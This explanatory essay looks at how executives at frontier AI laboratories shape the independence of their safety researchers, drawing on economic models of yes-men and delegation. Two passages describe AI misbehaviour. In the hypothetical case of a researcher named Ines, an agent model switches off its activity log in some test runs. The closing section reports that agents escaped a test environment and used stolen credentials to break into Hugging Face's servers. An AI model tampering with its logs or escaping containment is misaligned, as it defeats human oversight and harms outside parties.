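# Leadership authority and the independence of technical staff in AI laboratories

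## What does it mean for technical staff to be independent inside a company?

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models. People call them frontier AI companies, or laboratories, because several began as research groups and still employ many scientists. The technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build, test and study the models. The executives (the chief executive and senior managers) decide whom to hire and fire, what to pay them, who gets computing power, what researchers may publish and when a model goes on sale.

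A researcher at an AI laboratory is both an employee and a scientist, and her findings may be unwelcome to the people who pay her. The word "independent" covers several different freedoms, and a company can grant her one while withholding the rest.

### The parts of a frontier AI company

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him or her. Companies differ in who elects the board. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh its stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, describes an unusual arrangement in which a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly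 cast 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. One founder, Dario Amodei, is chief executive and a director, and another, Daniela Amodei, is president and chairs the board. Employees get a class of shares that carries votes on only a few matters. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On that reading, employees have real power over the company, but they can use it against the trust only when the founders agree with them.

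The research leadership, usually a chief scientist or chief research officer, ranks below the executives. It sets research directions and divides people and computers among the teams that design and train models. Safety teams test the models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to control them. Product teams turn the models into products customers will pay for.

Reporting lines change often. At OpenAI, Sam Altman is chief executive, but the president, Greg Brockman, runs the company day to day, according to reporting by The Verge summarised in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (Parekh, 2026). *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese under a new title, Vice President of Research and Safety. A month later OpenAI responded to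 a Financial Times report, described in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), that it had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, and stated that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Whether or not the team was disbanded, the people who measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon now work in the same part of the company as the people who build the model.

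They also use the same machines. Training a model, testing it and serving it to customers all take large numbers of specialised chips, which the industry calls "compute". Anthropic told investors that its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" its models depends on compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found that compute was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. The figure for all of 2023 was $433 million.

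Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). So a safety researcher who wants chips is probably competing more with colleagues who want to train the next model than with paying customers. Few safety teams have their own machines. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was set up to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, drew on the company's regular compute budget, which Fortune (2024) described as subject to reassessment every quarter. A team in that position has to ask the company's leaders for the compute it needs to look for flaws in the company's product.

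### Four freedoms

Independence can mean any of four very different freedoms for a researcher: to choose her problems, to reach her own conclusions, to tell other people about them, or to stop or delay something the company wants to do.

Ines is a safety researcher at a company that will release a new model in three weeks. The model is an agent that carries out long software jobs with little supervision, and the company logs everything it does so that staff can look for trouble afterwards. Her manager asks her to find out whether the model ever tampers with the log. Ines would rather study whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, which she considers the deeper problem, but the head of research has turned that project down twice. She isn't free to choose her problem, but she can decide how to study it. She designs 200 jobs, and the model switches the log off in nine of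 them.

Nine in 200 is 4.5%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 2.4% to 8.3%, and the product lead thinks the jobs were artificial anyway. Ines asks for 2,000 more runs. At the same rate of tampering, these would narrow the range to roughly 3.7% to 5.5%. They would also occupy chips that another team has booked, so her manager refuses and tells her to write up what she has. She writes that the log is not a reliable safeguard. Nobody edits the sentence, and nobody holds it against her at the next pay review. Ines is free to reach her own conclusion, though the refusal has left her with a weaker one than she could have had. (If her manager had made her write "rare anomalies in artificial settings", she would have lost that freedom. She would also have lost it if she had chosen those words herself with her bonus in mind, and in that event nobody else might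 ever have found out.)

The researcher's report goes to the head of safety and to the committee that decides on launches, and she may discuss it with any colleague. She may not send it to the board or to the outside evaluator, a separate organisation that tests the company's models. If she wants to publish, she must go through publication review, the company's internal approval process for research, and the reviewers will hold her paper until after the launch.

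The committee reads the report, talks about it for an hour, adds a second log and releases the model on schedule. No one has silenced Ines or disputed her number. She simply had no power over the date. (The committee may even have been right, if the second log works.)

Staff can also have these freedoms in other combinations. Suppose that no model can ship without Ines's signature. She can then stop a launch, but she still cannot choose her problems or publish her results. A more famous colleague might work on whatever he likes for years and never produce a finding relevant to a launch.

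In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist spoke out without stopping the work when he publicly called for the whole industry to slow down. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI reported on the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. He could call for a slowdown without hypocrisy, since a person can want every company to slow down together without wanting his own to do it alone. But although he held one of the most senior scientific posts in the industry and could argue his case publicly, the work he was worried about continued.

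The power to stop things seems to be the rarest of the four. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who believes technical staff may be the most powerful workforce in modern history concedes that perhaps no single employee can halt a release, because the leaders control the budgets. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how much of the company's research is now done by agents, says that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", but does not specify which people.

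### Terms for autonomy, authority and dissent

The management scholar Lotte Bailyn is associated with a distinction between strategic and operational autonomy, from the 1984 paper *Autonomy in the industrial R&D lab*. The textbook chapter *Job Design and Conflict*, following Bailyn, defines strategic autonomy as the freedom to set one's own research agenda. Operational autonomy, the only kind Ines had, is the freedom to decide how to carry out an agenda, including one set by somebody else.

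*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can always reverse a subordinate, but she will tend to approve whatever he proposes if he knows far more than she does and wants roughly the same things, which gives him real authority. If nobody on the launch committee can follow Ines's statistics, and the committee therefore does whatever she recommends, she has real authority over the launch but no formal authority.

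Scarcity may have a similar effect. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributed the influence of elite researchers to the shortage of people who can do their work, and reported that Brockman had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticised. The researchers had no right to decide on that gift. It is hard to establish whether their criticism changed his mind, because executives were also adapting to growing political hostility to AI.

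In *The scientist in American industry* (1960), the sociologist Simon Marcson drew a related distinction between executive authority, which comes with a position in the hierarchy, and colleague authority, which comes from standing among fellow scientists. Later writers on industrial research took up the second idea. *The Management of Scientific Manpower*, for instance, advises managers of scientists to rely more on colleague authority and frequent conversation than on formal control. The distinction is useful because it separates pressure from persuasion. When Ines's manager refuses her the chips, he is using executive authority. If a respected statistician convinces her that the 200 jobs really were artificial and she withdraws her conclusion, she is still independent.

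The economist Albert Hirschman described two responses open to a member of an organisation who stays unconvinced in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970): leaving, which he called exit, and objecting from within, which he called voice. The researcher Jacob Coxon combined exit with public protest when he resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices. Curi reported that several colleagues who had stayed then used voice to endorse his concerns.

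Independent judgement is the ability to reach and report a technical conclusion without being penalised if it is unwelcome. Of the four freedoms, it requires the freedom to conclude and enough of the freedom to tell for the conclusion to reach others unaltered. It doesn't require a say over the research agenda, or a veto.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

A second engineer can check a claim that a bridge will carry its load by redoing the calculations from the drawings, but hardly anyone can redo Ines's test. An outsider would need the unreleased model, the logs and many chips, all of which belong to the company. Aghion and Tirole called information "hard" if the recipient can verify it at no cost, and "soft" if the recipient cannot and must treat it as a mere suggestion. Ines's result may be fairly hard for a colleague at the next desk, but it is soft for a regulator, a customer or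 a journalist.

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, relayed the story, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. That is a lot of sources for a news story, but it doesn't show what share of the staff agrees. Members of the public cannot test the models themselves, so they can only decide how far to trust the people talking. That depends in part on whether those people's colleagues were equally free to disagree with them.

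Outsiders can rely less on a clean report when researchers are afraid to report the faults they find. Suppose that 20 in every 100 models have a serious fault and that the researchers' tests catch every one. If the researchers report everything they find, every model with a clean report is sound. If fear for their careers leads them to leave out half of the faults, there will be 90 clean reports, of which 10 are wrong, so a model with a clean report has a one-in-nine chance of a serious fault. If they leave out all of the faults, the chance is one in five, the same as if nobody had run a test. An outsider can't tell from a clean report which of these cases applies. Where others can repeat the tests, they will find the missing faults sooner or later, and it matters much less whether the original researcher was free to report them.

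### The employer's claim

An employer is entitled to direct the work it pays for. In a definition quoted by Aghion and Tirole, Herbert Simon said a worker accepts authority when he lets the boss's decisions determine what he does, within an agreed "area of acceptance". Ines took her job knowing that other people would set her projects. With compute costing billions of dollars a quarter, somebody has to choose among proposals, and researchers have a stake in their own. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a subordinate may recommend the project that offers him better career prospects or less effort, and a superior who lets him decide loses control over the choice.

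Vetoes also raise a practical worry, because if any one of several hundred researchers could stop a launch, the most cautious would set the company's schedule, whether or not she was right. Executives, unlike Ines, answer to the board for a bad decision. A company whose policies depend on winning over its scientists can also be hard to deal with. People in Washington complained to Curi that AI companies sometimes opposed regulation and sometimes supported it, and a source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

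Companies also have legitimate secrets. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which it said broke the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Curi took the dismissals as a signal that the company would tolerate only so much dissent. Outsiders have little way to tell whether such a dismissal was for security, for dissent, or for both.

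These arguments are strong against a general right to choose problems or stop launches, but much weaker against the freedom to reach a conclusion, because a company that pays for a measurement and then dictates the answer has wasted its money. Executives can fairly say that how much risk to accept is their decision, but a measured result such as the 4.5% is not. A sentence like "the log is not a reliable safeguard" combines a finding with a judgment about acceptable risk. The freedom to tell others is the hardest to settle, because the same report can describe a danger that the public has every reason to know about and include technical details that would help a rival or a thief.

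## Why might researchers tell leaders what they want to hear?

Researchers' findings can drift towards an executive's opinion even when nobody dictates the findings. Economists have described several ways this can happen among people who are competent and not especially dishonest. None of the three models below is about AI companies, and some of the models' assumptions fit these companies much better than others.

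### Rewarding agreement

Some firms cannot measure what a worker produces and have to rely on a supervisor's impression. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that when such a firm tries to make its workers work hard, it also gives them a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

*Why Yes Men*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a boss who has a rough estimate of some number and pays an employee to produce a better one. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so he can only compare her estimate with his own. He has good reason to reward her for coming close, because two honest estimates of the same number tend to be near each other, and hers will be nearer if she has worked hard. But the reward also gives her a reason to find out what he thinks.

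Suppose a manager wants to know what percentage of harmful requests gets past an AI model's safety filter. Call the true percentage x. The manager has a private estimate, m, and a researcher runs a test that gives her a finding, s. She has also picked up a hint, h, about what the manager thinks, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. She files a report, r, and the manager docks her bonus by c(r − m)², that is, by c dollars times the square of the gap between her report and his estimate. (Prendergast's worker, as de Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, describe him, earns a reward if his report is close enough to the manager's estimate. A sliding penalty makes the sums easier.)

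Let M be the average squared error of the manager's estimate, S the average squared error of the researcher's finding, and H the average squared distance between the hint and what the manager really thinks. Suppose M = 3, so the manager is typically off by about 1.7 percentage points, and H = 4, so the hint is typically 2 points away from the manager's real view. A careful test has S = 1 and a careless one has S = 9. The errors are unrelated, and nobody has any other information about x.

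The researcher loses least by reporting her best guess of m, which isn't the same as her best guess of x. It is a weighted average of her finding and the hint:

r = (1 − w)s + wh, where w = (S + M) / (S + M + H)

After a careful test, a researcher gives equal weight to her own result and to what she has heard her manager believes. If she finds that 8% of harmful requests get through, and has heard that the manager believes the figure is 4%, she reports 6%.

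The average squared gap that remains between her report and his estimate is H(S + M) / (S + M + H), which comes to 2 after a careful test and 3 after a careless one. Care therefore saves her c dollars. If she would pay $5,000 to avoid the extra work, any c above $5,000 gets the manager a careful test, at the price of a report halfway to his own opinion. (Someone who dislikes misreporting will shade less, but enough money will still move her.)

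The manager can undo only part of the shading. Suppose his estimate is really 5%, so the hint she heard was a point off. He knows that she splits the difference, so he can double her 6 and subtract his own 5, which gives him 7. Her finding was 8, and he can't recover it without knowing what she heard. His reconstruction typically misses the true percentage by about 2.2 points (the square root of S + H), compared with 1 point for her finding.

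On a flat salary, she would have no reason to shade her findings, but she would also have no reason to take care. An honest but careless finding would be off by 3 points, compared with 2.2 for a reconstruction, so this manager should keep the penalty. If careless tests had been off by only 2 points, he should have dropped it. Prendergast shows more generally that a firm may do best to give up incentive contracts to keep its workers honest.

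Only the hint about the manager's opinion distorts her report. Without a hint, w is zero and she reports what she found. If she knows his opinion exactly, w is 1 and she repeats it, so the test is worthless. The manager should therefore keep his opinion to himself. Overcoming Bias points out that bosses with yes-men around them usually share their opinions instead, and suggests that this is because they have bosses of their own, who will think less of a manager whose staff disagree with him. De Bettignies and Zabojnik found a separate reason for managers to stay quiet. A worker who already has the manager's information may put less effort into finding more, although he also wastes less time rediscovering what the manager knows.

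The closest thing to a field test supports the value of secrecy. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) worked with two Chinese provincial governments that employed 3,785 graduates on two-year contracts in rural townships. Each graduate had two supervisors, and a good evaluation could win her a permanent post. The economists picked one supervisor at random as the evaluator. They told some graduates which one it was at the start of the year and didn't tell the others until the end. When a graduate knew, the evaluator rated her more highly than the other supervisor did, and she put more effort into the evaluator's assignments. When she didn't know, the gap disappeared and her work improved. People evidently direct their effort towards whoever judges them, as Prendergast's argument requires. But these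 graduates were choosing whose tasks to do, not whether to report an awkward fact, so the experiment leaves open how far they would misreport a measurement.

Other economists doubt that firms can't avoid the problem. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, proved that a well-designed contract can get a worker both to make the effort and to tell the truth. The trade-off is therefore not inevitable, but an annual review based on a manager's impressions is very different from an optimal contract. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that firms which rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem is in government. This argument holds only if the losses come soon enough, and a company that underestimates a rare danger in its product may earn a great deal before the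 danger causes harm.

Rivalry among colleagues can encourage either agreement or defiance. Nyman and Cummins (2013), in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, found that employees who compete for the same prize may agree too much with preconceived notions even when they have good information of their own. But Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, described a person who defies an instruction to show that he trusts his own information and is therefore capable. AI researchers with reputations outside their company have an audience for such defiance.

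Prendergast's central assumption, that nobody can check the answer, holds for only part of the work at an AI company. If a researcher reports that a new model solves 80% of a set of programming problems, another team can rerun the test, and a manager can reward accuracy directly. But nobody can check an estimate of the chance that a safeguard will fail against an attack no one has thought of yet. The pressure to agree should therefore be weakest on measurements of what a model can do and strongest on judgements about rare harms. Prendergast also assumes that subordinates get only a noisy hint of the boss's opinion, which fits AI companies badly because their executives discuss the dangers of AI in public. In Prendergast's model, less noise leads to more conformity and less effort.

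### Who decides, and who bothers to find out

A researcher can also fail to inform his leaders by not looking very hard, or by looking and keeping quiet. Aghion and Tirole offered an explanation of both in the model behind their distinction between formal and real authority. A leader (she) and a researcher (he) can carry out at most one of several projects, which look identical until somebody investigates. Some would be so bad that neither person would pick one blindly. The model has these ingredients:

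- B is what the leader gets from her favourite project, and b is what the researcher gets from his. His b covers things like career prospects and interesting work, since his pay is fixed.
- α is the leader's congruence, the share of B she can expect if they carry out his favourite project. β is the researcher's congruence, the share of b he can expect from hers.
- E is the leader's effort, measured as the probability that she learns what every project is worth. e is the same for the researcher.
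- G(E) and g(e) are the costs of that effort, which rise more and more steeply.

Suppose the leader keeps the right to decide. With probability E she is informed and takes her favourite. Otherwise, if the researcher is informed, she approves his favourite, because αB is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Their net payoffs are:

Leader: EB + (1 − E)eαB − G(E)

Researcher: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

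Each of them adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Writing G′ and g′ for the cost of a little more effort, this gives:

(1 − αe)B = G′(E)

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

The researcher's effort pays off only when the leader is uninformed, so the more she investigates, the less he does.

If the leader hands over the decision, the researcher takes his favourite whenever he is informed and falls back on her suggestion when he isn't. Her net payoff becomes eαB + (1 − e)EB − G(E), and his becomes eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e). The effort conditions are now:

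(1 − e)B = G′(E)

(1 − βE)b = g′(e)

He has more reason to find things out, because she can no longer overrule him, and she has less.

For example, let B and b both equal 1, let α and β both equal 0.6, and let the costs be E² for the leader and 0.625e² for the researcher. The marginal costs are then 2E and 1.25e. When the leader decides, the conditions are 1 − 0.6e = 2E and 1 − E = 1.25e, which give e = 0.53 and E = 0.34. When the researcher decides, they are 1 − e = 2E and 1 − 0.6E = 1.25e, which give e = 0.74 and E = 0.13. The lower half of the table shows the results when the leader's congruence is cut to 0.3.

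| Leader's congruence (α) | Who decides | Leader's effort (E) | Researcher's effort (e) | Leader's net payoff | Researcher's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Leader | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | Researcher | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | Leader | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | Researcher | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

In the top half, the leader's payoff rises from 0.43 to 0.46 when the researcher chooses the projects, because his initiative lets her investigate much less. The deduction for her effort falls from 0.12 to 0.02, which more than offsets the drop in the projects' value to her from 0.55 to 0.48. Under these assumptions about effort, she should hand over the decision only if her congruence is above roughly one half.

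Aghion and Tirole then supposed that the researcher had early information that would make the leader's investigation easier, and asked whether he would pass it on. If she becomes informed, he can expect βb. If she doesn't, he gets his own way with probability e, so he can expect eb. He therefore speaks up only when β is greater than e. In the example, β is 0.6 and e is 0.53, so he tells her. If β were 0.4, he would keep the information to himself, without being threatened or telling a lie, because he would expect her to use it to choose something he likes less. A researcher who holds the right to decide always gains from a better-informed leader, although Aghion and Tirole doubted that this would hold if his pay could vary.

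An adviser may slant his advice even when he wants almost exactly what his boss wants. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) model an adviser who shares his boss's preferences except that he ignores the value to her of rejecting every project. Because she might reject them all, he recommends whichever project looks better to her, even though another would sometimes be better for both of them.

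One way for leaders to restore some of the researcher's initiative without giving up the decision is to be too busy to interfere. Aghion and Tirole concluded that the best-run organisation always gives its leaders somewhat more people than they can supervise comfortably. They remarked that a leader would do better still to promise to spend less time supervising, except that nobody would believe her. In the worked example, the leader also ends up slightly worse off if investigating becomes a quarter easier for her. She investigates more, the researcher's effort falls from 0.53 to 0.39, and her own net payoff falls from 0.433 to 0.430. AI agents that rerun experiments and summarise them for executives might have this effect, unless they also make the researcher's own investigations easier.

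Urgency has a similar effect. When a product will soon be obsolete, each day of checking uses up a larger share of its useful life, so the leader is more likely to approve the proposal. AI companies replace their models every few months, so this part of the theory fits them well. But urgency favours whoever is making the proposal, so a deadline gives real authority to a product team that wants to launch and probably takes it from a safety researcher who wants more time.

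*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which one player could keep authority or delegate it. Players often kept it when they would have earned more by delegating. Those in control put in too much effort, and many subordinates put in too little, even though this reduced their own earnings. If executives are like these players, they will delegate less than is optimal in Aghion and Tirole's model, and their researchers will find out less.

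The assumption that the researcher knows things the leader doesn't fits an AI laboratory, though less well where the leader is a working scientist. Aghion and Tirole predicted that leaders will keep the decisions they understand well. They also assumed that the researcher starts with no pet project. When a referee asked about a researcher who has one, they showed that giving him the decision could reduce his effort, since he can fall back on that project. In the example, a pet project worth 0.7 to him would cut his effort from 0.53 to 0.24. They proposed that the leader rule out the project in advance or keep a veto over it. Many AI researchers arrive with a research programme in mind, so the objection matters more in an AI laboratory than it might in a factory.

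The model fits AI laboratories worst in its assumptions about what the leader and the researcher want. It assumes that the leader wants profit and that a researcher with a high α prefers projects that suit the leader. A company that wants an honest opinion on whether to delay a profitable launch may need a researcher whose interests differ more from the leader's, but the model includes no benefit from that difference.

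### When a free scientist is worth more than a directed one

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a leader can hand over a decision and keep her promise not to take it back. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, assumed that a firm's owner can't, because once she has hired a scientist she will always direct him to the most profitable work. She might do this by buying equipment that is useful only for that work. At an AI company, she could do it by allocating chips. In their account, a university differs from a firm in making a binding promise to leave such choices to the scientist.

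An idea must pass through k stages before it becomes a product worth V. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative one that brings the product no closer. He learns which he prefers only after seeing the idea, and α is now the probability that he prefers the practical one. R is what he could earn in another line of work, and z is the money that would compensate him for taking the approach he likes less.

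A scientist who is sure of his freedom will work for R. One who expects to take orders will want R + (1 − α)z, because he will dislike his instructions with probability 1 − α. This is why free scientists accept lower pay, and Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that biologists do give up salary for freedom. At the last stage, one scientist brings in:

Directed: pV − R − (1 − α)z

Free: αpV − R

Subtracting one from the other leaves (1 − α)(pV − z), so giving orders is better whenever pV is greater than z. Orders change something only when the two disagree, and then giving them gains pV and loses z. The chance of a disagreement, 1 − α, affects the size of the difference but not which arrangement is better.

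Suppose a scientist could earn $100,000 elsewhere, has an even chance of preferring the practical approach to a project, and would want an extra $300,000 to take that approach if he preferred another. He would accept $100,000 if he could choose his approach, but would need $250,000 if the owner could direct him. Suppose also that the practical approach has a 50% chance of success and any other approach earns the owner nothing. If success is worth $1 million, the owner can expect to make $250,000 by directing him and $150,000 by leaving him free. If success is worth $450,000, the owner can expect to lose $25,000 by directing him but make $12,500 by leaving him free. An owner who can't credibly promise freedom will abandon that second project, although it was worth doing.

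Success at an early stage of research is worth only as much as the chance to attempt the next stage. Aghion and colleagues imagined a drug worth $10 billion that must pass through ten stages. If success at the first stage leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the other nine, it is worth only about $10 million, which is small enough for scientists' wages to matter. This leads to their main result, that scientists should have freedom early in a line of research and direction late, never the other way round.

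Another example has eight stages, a variable number of scientists and a product worth 100. The best plan leaves scientists free for three stages and directs them for five, with an expected payoff of 2.08 and a 7.8% chance of producing the product. If a firm takes over after the first stage, those figures fall to 0.06 and 4.4%, because the firm's scientists are expensive and it hires too few of them. The example somewhat overstates the benefit of freedom because it sets R to zero, so free scientists cost nothing.

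The case for researchers' freedom is even stronger if the alternative approach sometimes opens up new lines of research that a firm would consider too remote to pursue. Aghion and colleagues cited a study of 49 venture-backed start-ups, only one of which changed its core line of business, as suggestive evidence that firms develop ideas narrowly. They conceded that this was hardly a sharp test. A start-up may stick to its plan simply because the plan was good.

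Some firms allow some freedom. The paper mentions 3M and Google, which let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. To explain this, the paper's model lets the owner choose how much effort to spend on learning enough to give orders. She spends more as the payoff gets closer, so the firm becomes more authoritarian as a project nears completion. An AI researcher who joined when a product was years away may find that he has lost his freedom even though no one changed the policy.

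Aghion and colleagues' assumptions about labour fit an AI company poorly. They assumed an endless supply of interchangeable scientists whose alternative might be driving a taxi. A leading AI researcher's alternative is an offer from a rival laboratory, so R, the value of that alternative, is very high. Their remarks on how scientists differ fit better. Some scientists may refuse to take orders at any salary, so only an employer that can promise them freedom can hire them.

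The model also leaves out the cost of chips. If free and directed research on a project use the same number of chips, that cost doesn't affect the choice between them. But αz must be greater than R for free research to survive where directed research can't, and if each scientist also uses chips costing K, αz must be greater than R + K. For the scientist in the example, αz is $150,000 and R is $100,000, so $50,000 worth of chips is enough to break the condition. Research that needs only a whiteboard and a small model may still meet it, but an experiment that occupies thousands of chips almost certainly doesn't, unless the researcher would give up a very large amount of pay for the freedom to run it.

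## How do hiring, dismissal and reorganisation give executives power over research?

The models in the previous section describe what a researcher does once she has a job. Executives also decide who gets the job, which team it belongs to and how long she keeps it. These powers let them change what a company learns about its AI systems without asking anyone to alter a finding.

### Choosing people who agree

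Staff come to share their leaders' outlook through several processes, only some of which executives control. Most people who think a company is reckless don't apply to work there. Interviewers already work at the company and tend to like candidates whose opinions seem sensible to them. Leaders promote people they trust, who then interview the next candidates. The staff who disagree most with the leaders are also the most likely to leave.

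Small differences in who leaves and who is hired add up. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, half of whom worry that it releases models too fast. Each year 20% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others leave, and one in three of the replacements is worried. After five years only 32 of the 100 would be worried, and the number would eventually settle at about 20. Even if half of the replacements were worried, the number would still fall, though more slowly, to about 33, because worried researchers would keep leaving at a higher rate.

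Some of those departures are public. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI noisily around a single week in February. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, explained his decision in a two-page letter. An OpenAI researcher resigned the same week because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT could be used to manipulate users, according to the American radio station KFGO. Her successor will probably object less to the advertising.

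According to TNW's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*, OpenAI almost entirely rebuilt its leadership in 18 months around selling to businesses and running operations, and most of its research-minded executives left. If leaders hire people like themselves, that change will eventually reach the research teams.

AI companies don't publish their reasons for rejecting applicants, so it is hard to find out how far they screen for opinion. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness, to run the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). This is some evidence against such screening, since a company that wanted only people who shared its outlook would have been unlikely to recruit from Anthropic.

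Selection also has a respectable purpose. As Aghion and Tirole's model implies, a company that hires for agreement can afford to give its researchers a great deal of freedom, and they may use it sincerely to reach the conclusions their leaders expected. Prendergast's yes-man at least knows that he is shading his report. A researcher whom the company hired for her optimism has nothing to shade, so neither a promise of protection nor a better bonus scheme would change what she writes. (Cautious companies can have the same trouble in reverse, if they hire few people who think the dangers exaggerated.)

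### Moving the team

An executive who wants less of some kind of research can dissolve the team that does it. The researchers keep their salaries and join other teams, where new managers give them new problems. They have little grievance because they have suffered no obvious penalty. But they can lose the old team's agenda, its claim on chips and a head who could argue for both.

The people who still do the work may also stop seeing each other's results. Suppose a new model is slightly better than the last one at biology, at hacking and at working unsupervised. A researcher who sees all three results may be alarmed by the combination, but researchers on three separate teams would each see only a small improvement.

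OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety work. It dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, and that October it broke up the team that advised on its readiness for human-level AI. In February 2026 it ended its Mission Alignment team, whose job was to explain and promote the company's mission, and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist. He had left by August, according to TNW.

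The Preparedness team lasted longer, but its leadership changed repeatedly. OpenAI set it up in 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, and moved him to research on AI reasoning in July 2024 without a public announcement. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee who considered him the only person in a safety role with any power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in the spring of 2025, announcing that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team. Scandinaro held it for about five months, until OpenAI reportedly broke up the team in July 2026, and now studies the implications of self-improving AI. All three stayed at the company after leaving the post, and none seems to have held it for a full year.

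Such short terms matter because a safety leader needs time to build the expertise and trust that give her authority. But some of this turnover was probably voluntary. Candela wrote that years of management had taken him away from hands-on work, and he seemed delighted to return to it. OpenAI also rotates some safety posts deliberately. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the leaders of its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges which precautions a model needs, serve one-year terms to give the committee fresh perspectives.

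OpenAI denies that it disbanded the Preparedness team, but either way, senior staff in separate teams now handle separate risks. In defence of that arrangement, TNW argued that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, whereas specialists who sit beside the engineers may get a problem fixed. In early August, days after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company called critical. OpenAI was evidently still willing to show restraint after the reorganisation, but it hasn't disclosed who made the decision, so it is unclear whether the researchers had any more power over it than Ines had over her launch date.

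A list of safety teams that no longer exist does not show that executives target safety. By August 2026, Business Insider had counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI that year, including its chief revenue officer. Her departure alone does not show that the company has lost interest in revenue. A fair test would compare how long safety teams and their leaders last with how long other teams and leaders last at the same company.

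### Dismissal without an explanation

Most employees in the United States work "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law does not forbid, and they can quit at any time. The forbidden reasons include race, sex and certain kinds of whistleblowing, and a contract can add protection. An employer does not generally have to give a reason, and its lawyers may advise against giving one because the former employee could dispute it in court or sue for defamation. In Britain, most employees who have served a qualifying period can challenge a dismissal that lacks a fair reason.

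An unexplained dismissal can silence colleagues who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a researcher talks to an outside evaluator every week. Losing her job would cost her $500,000, and passing on a useful remark is worth $5,000 to her because she cares about the evaluator's work. She will keep the remark to herself if she sees more than a 1% chance that it would get her dismissed.

Now the company dismisses a colleague who talked to the same evaluator. If it announces that he gave away the code for a new model, she can carry on as before, because she has never done anything like that. If it announces only that he mishandled sensitive information, she has to wonder whether he did so in a conversation like hers, and her estimate of the risk could easily reach 1%. She may even believe that the company was right to dismiss him, but she still doesn't know what is forbidden, so she also avoids saying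 things that may be allowed.

### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

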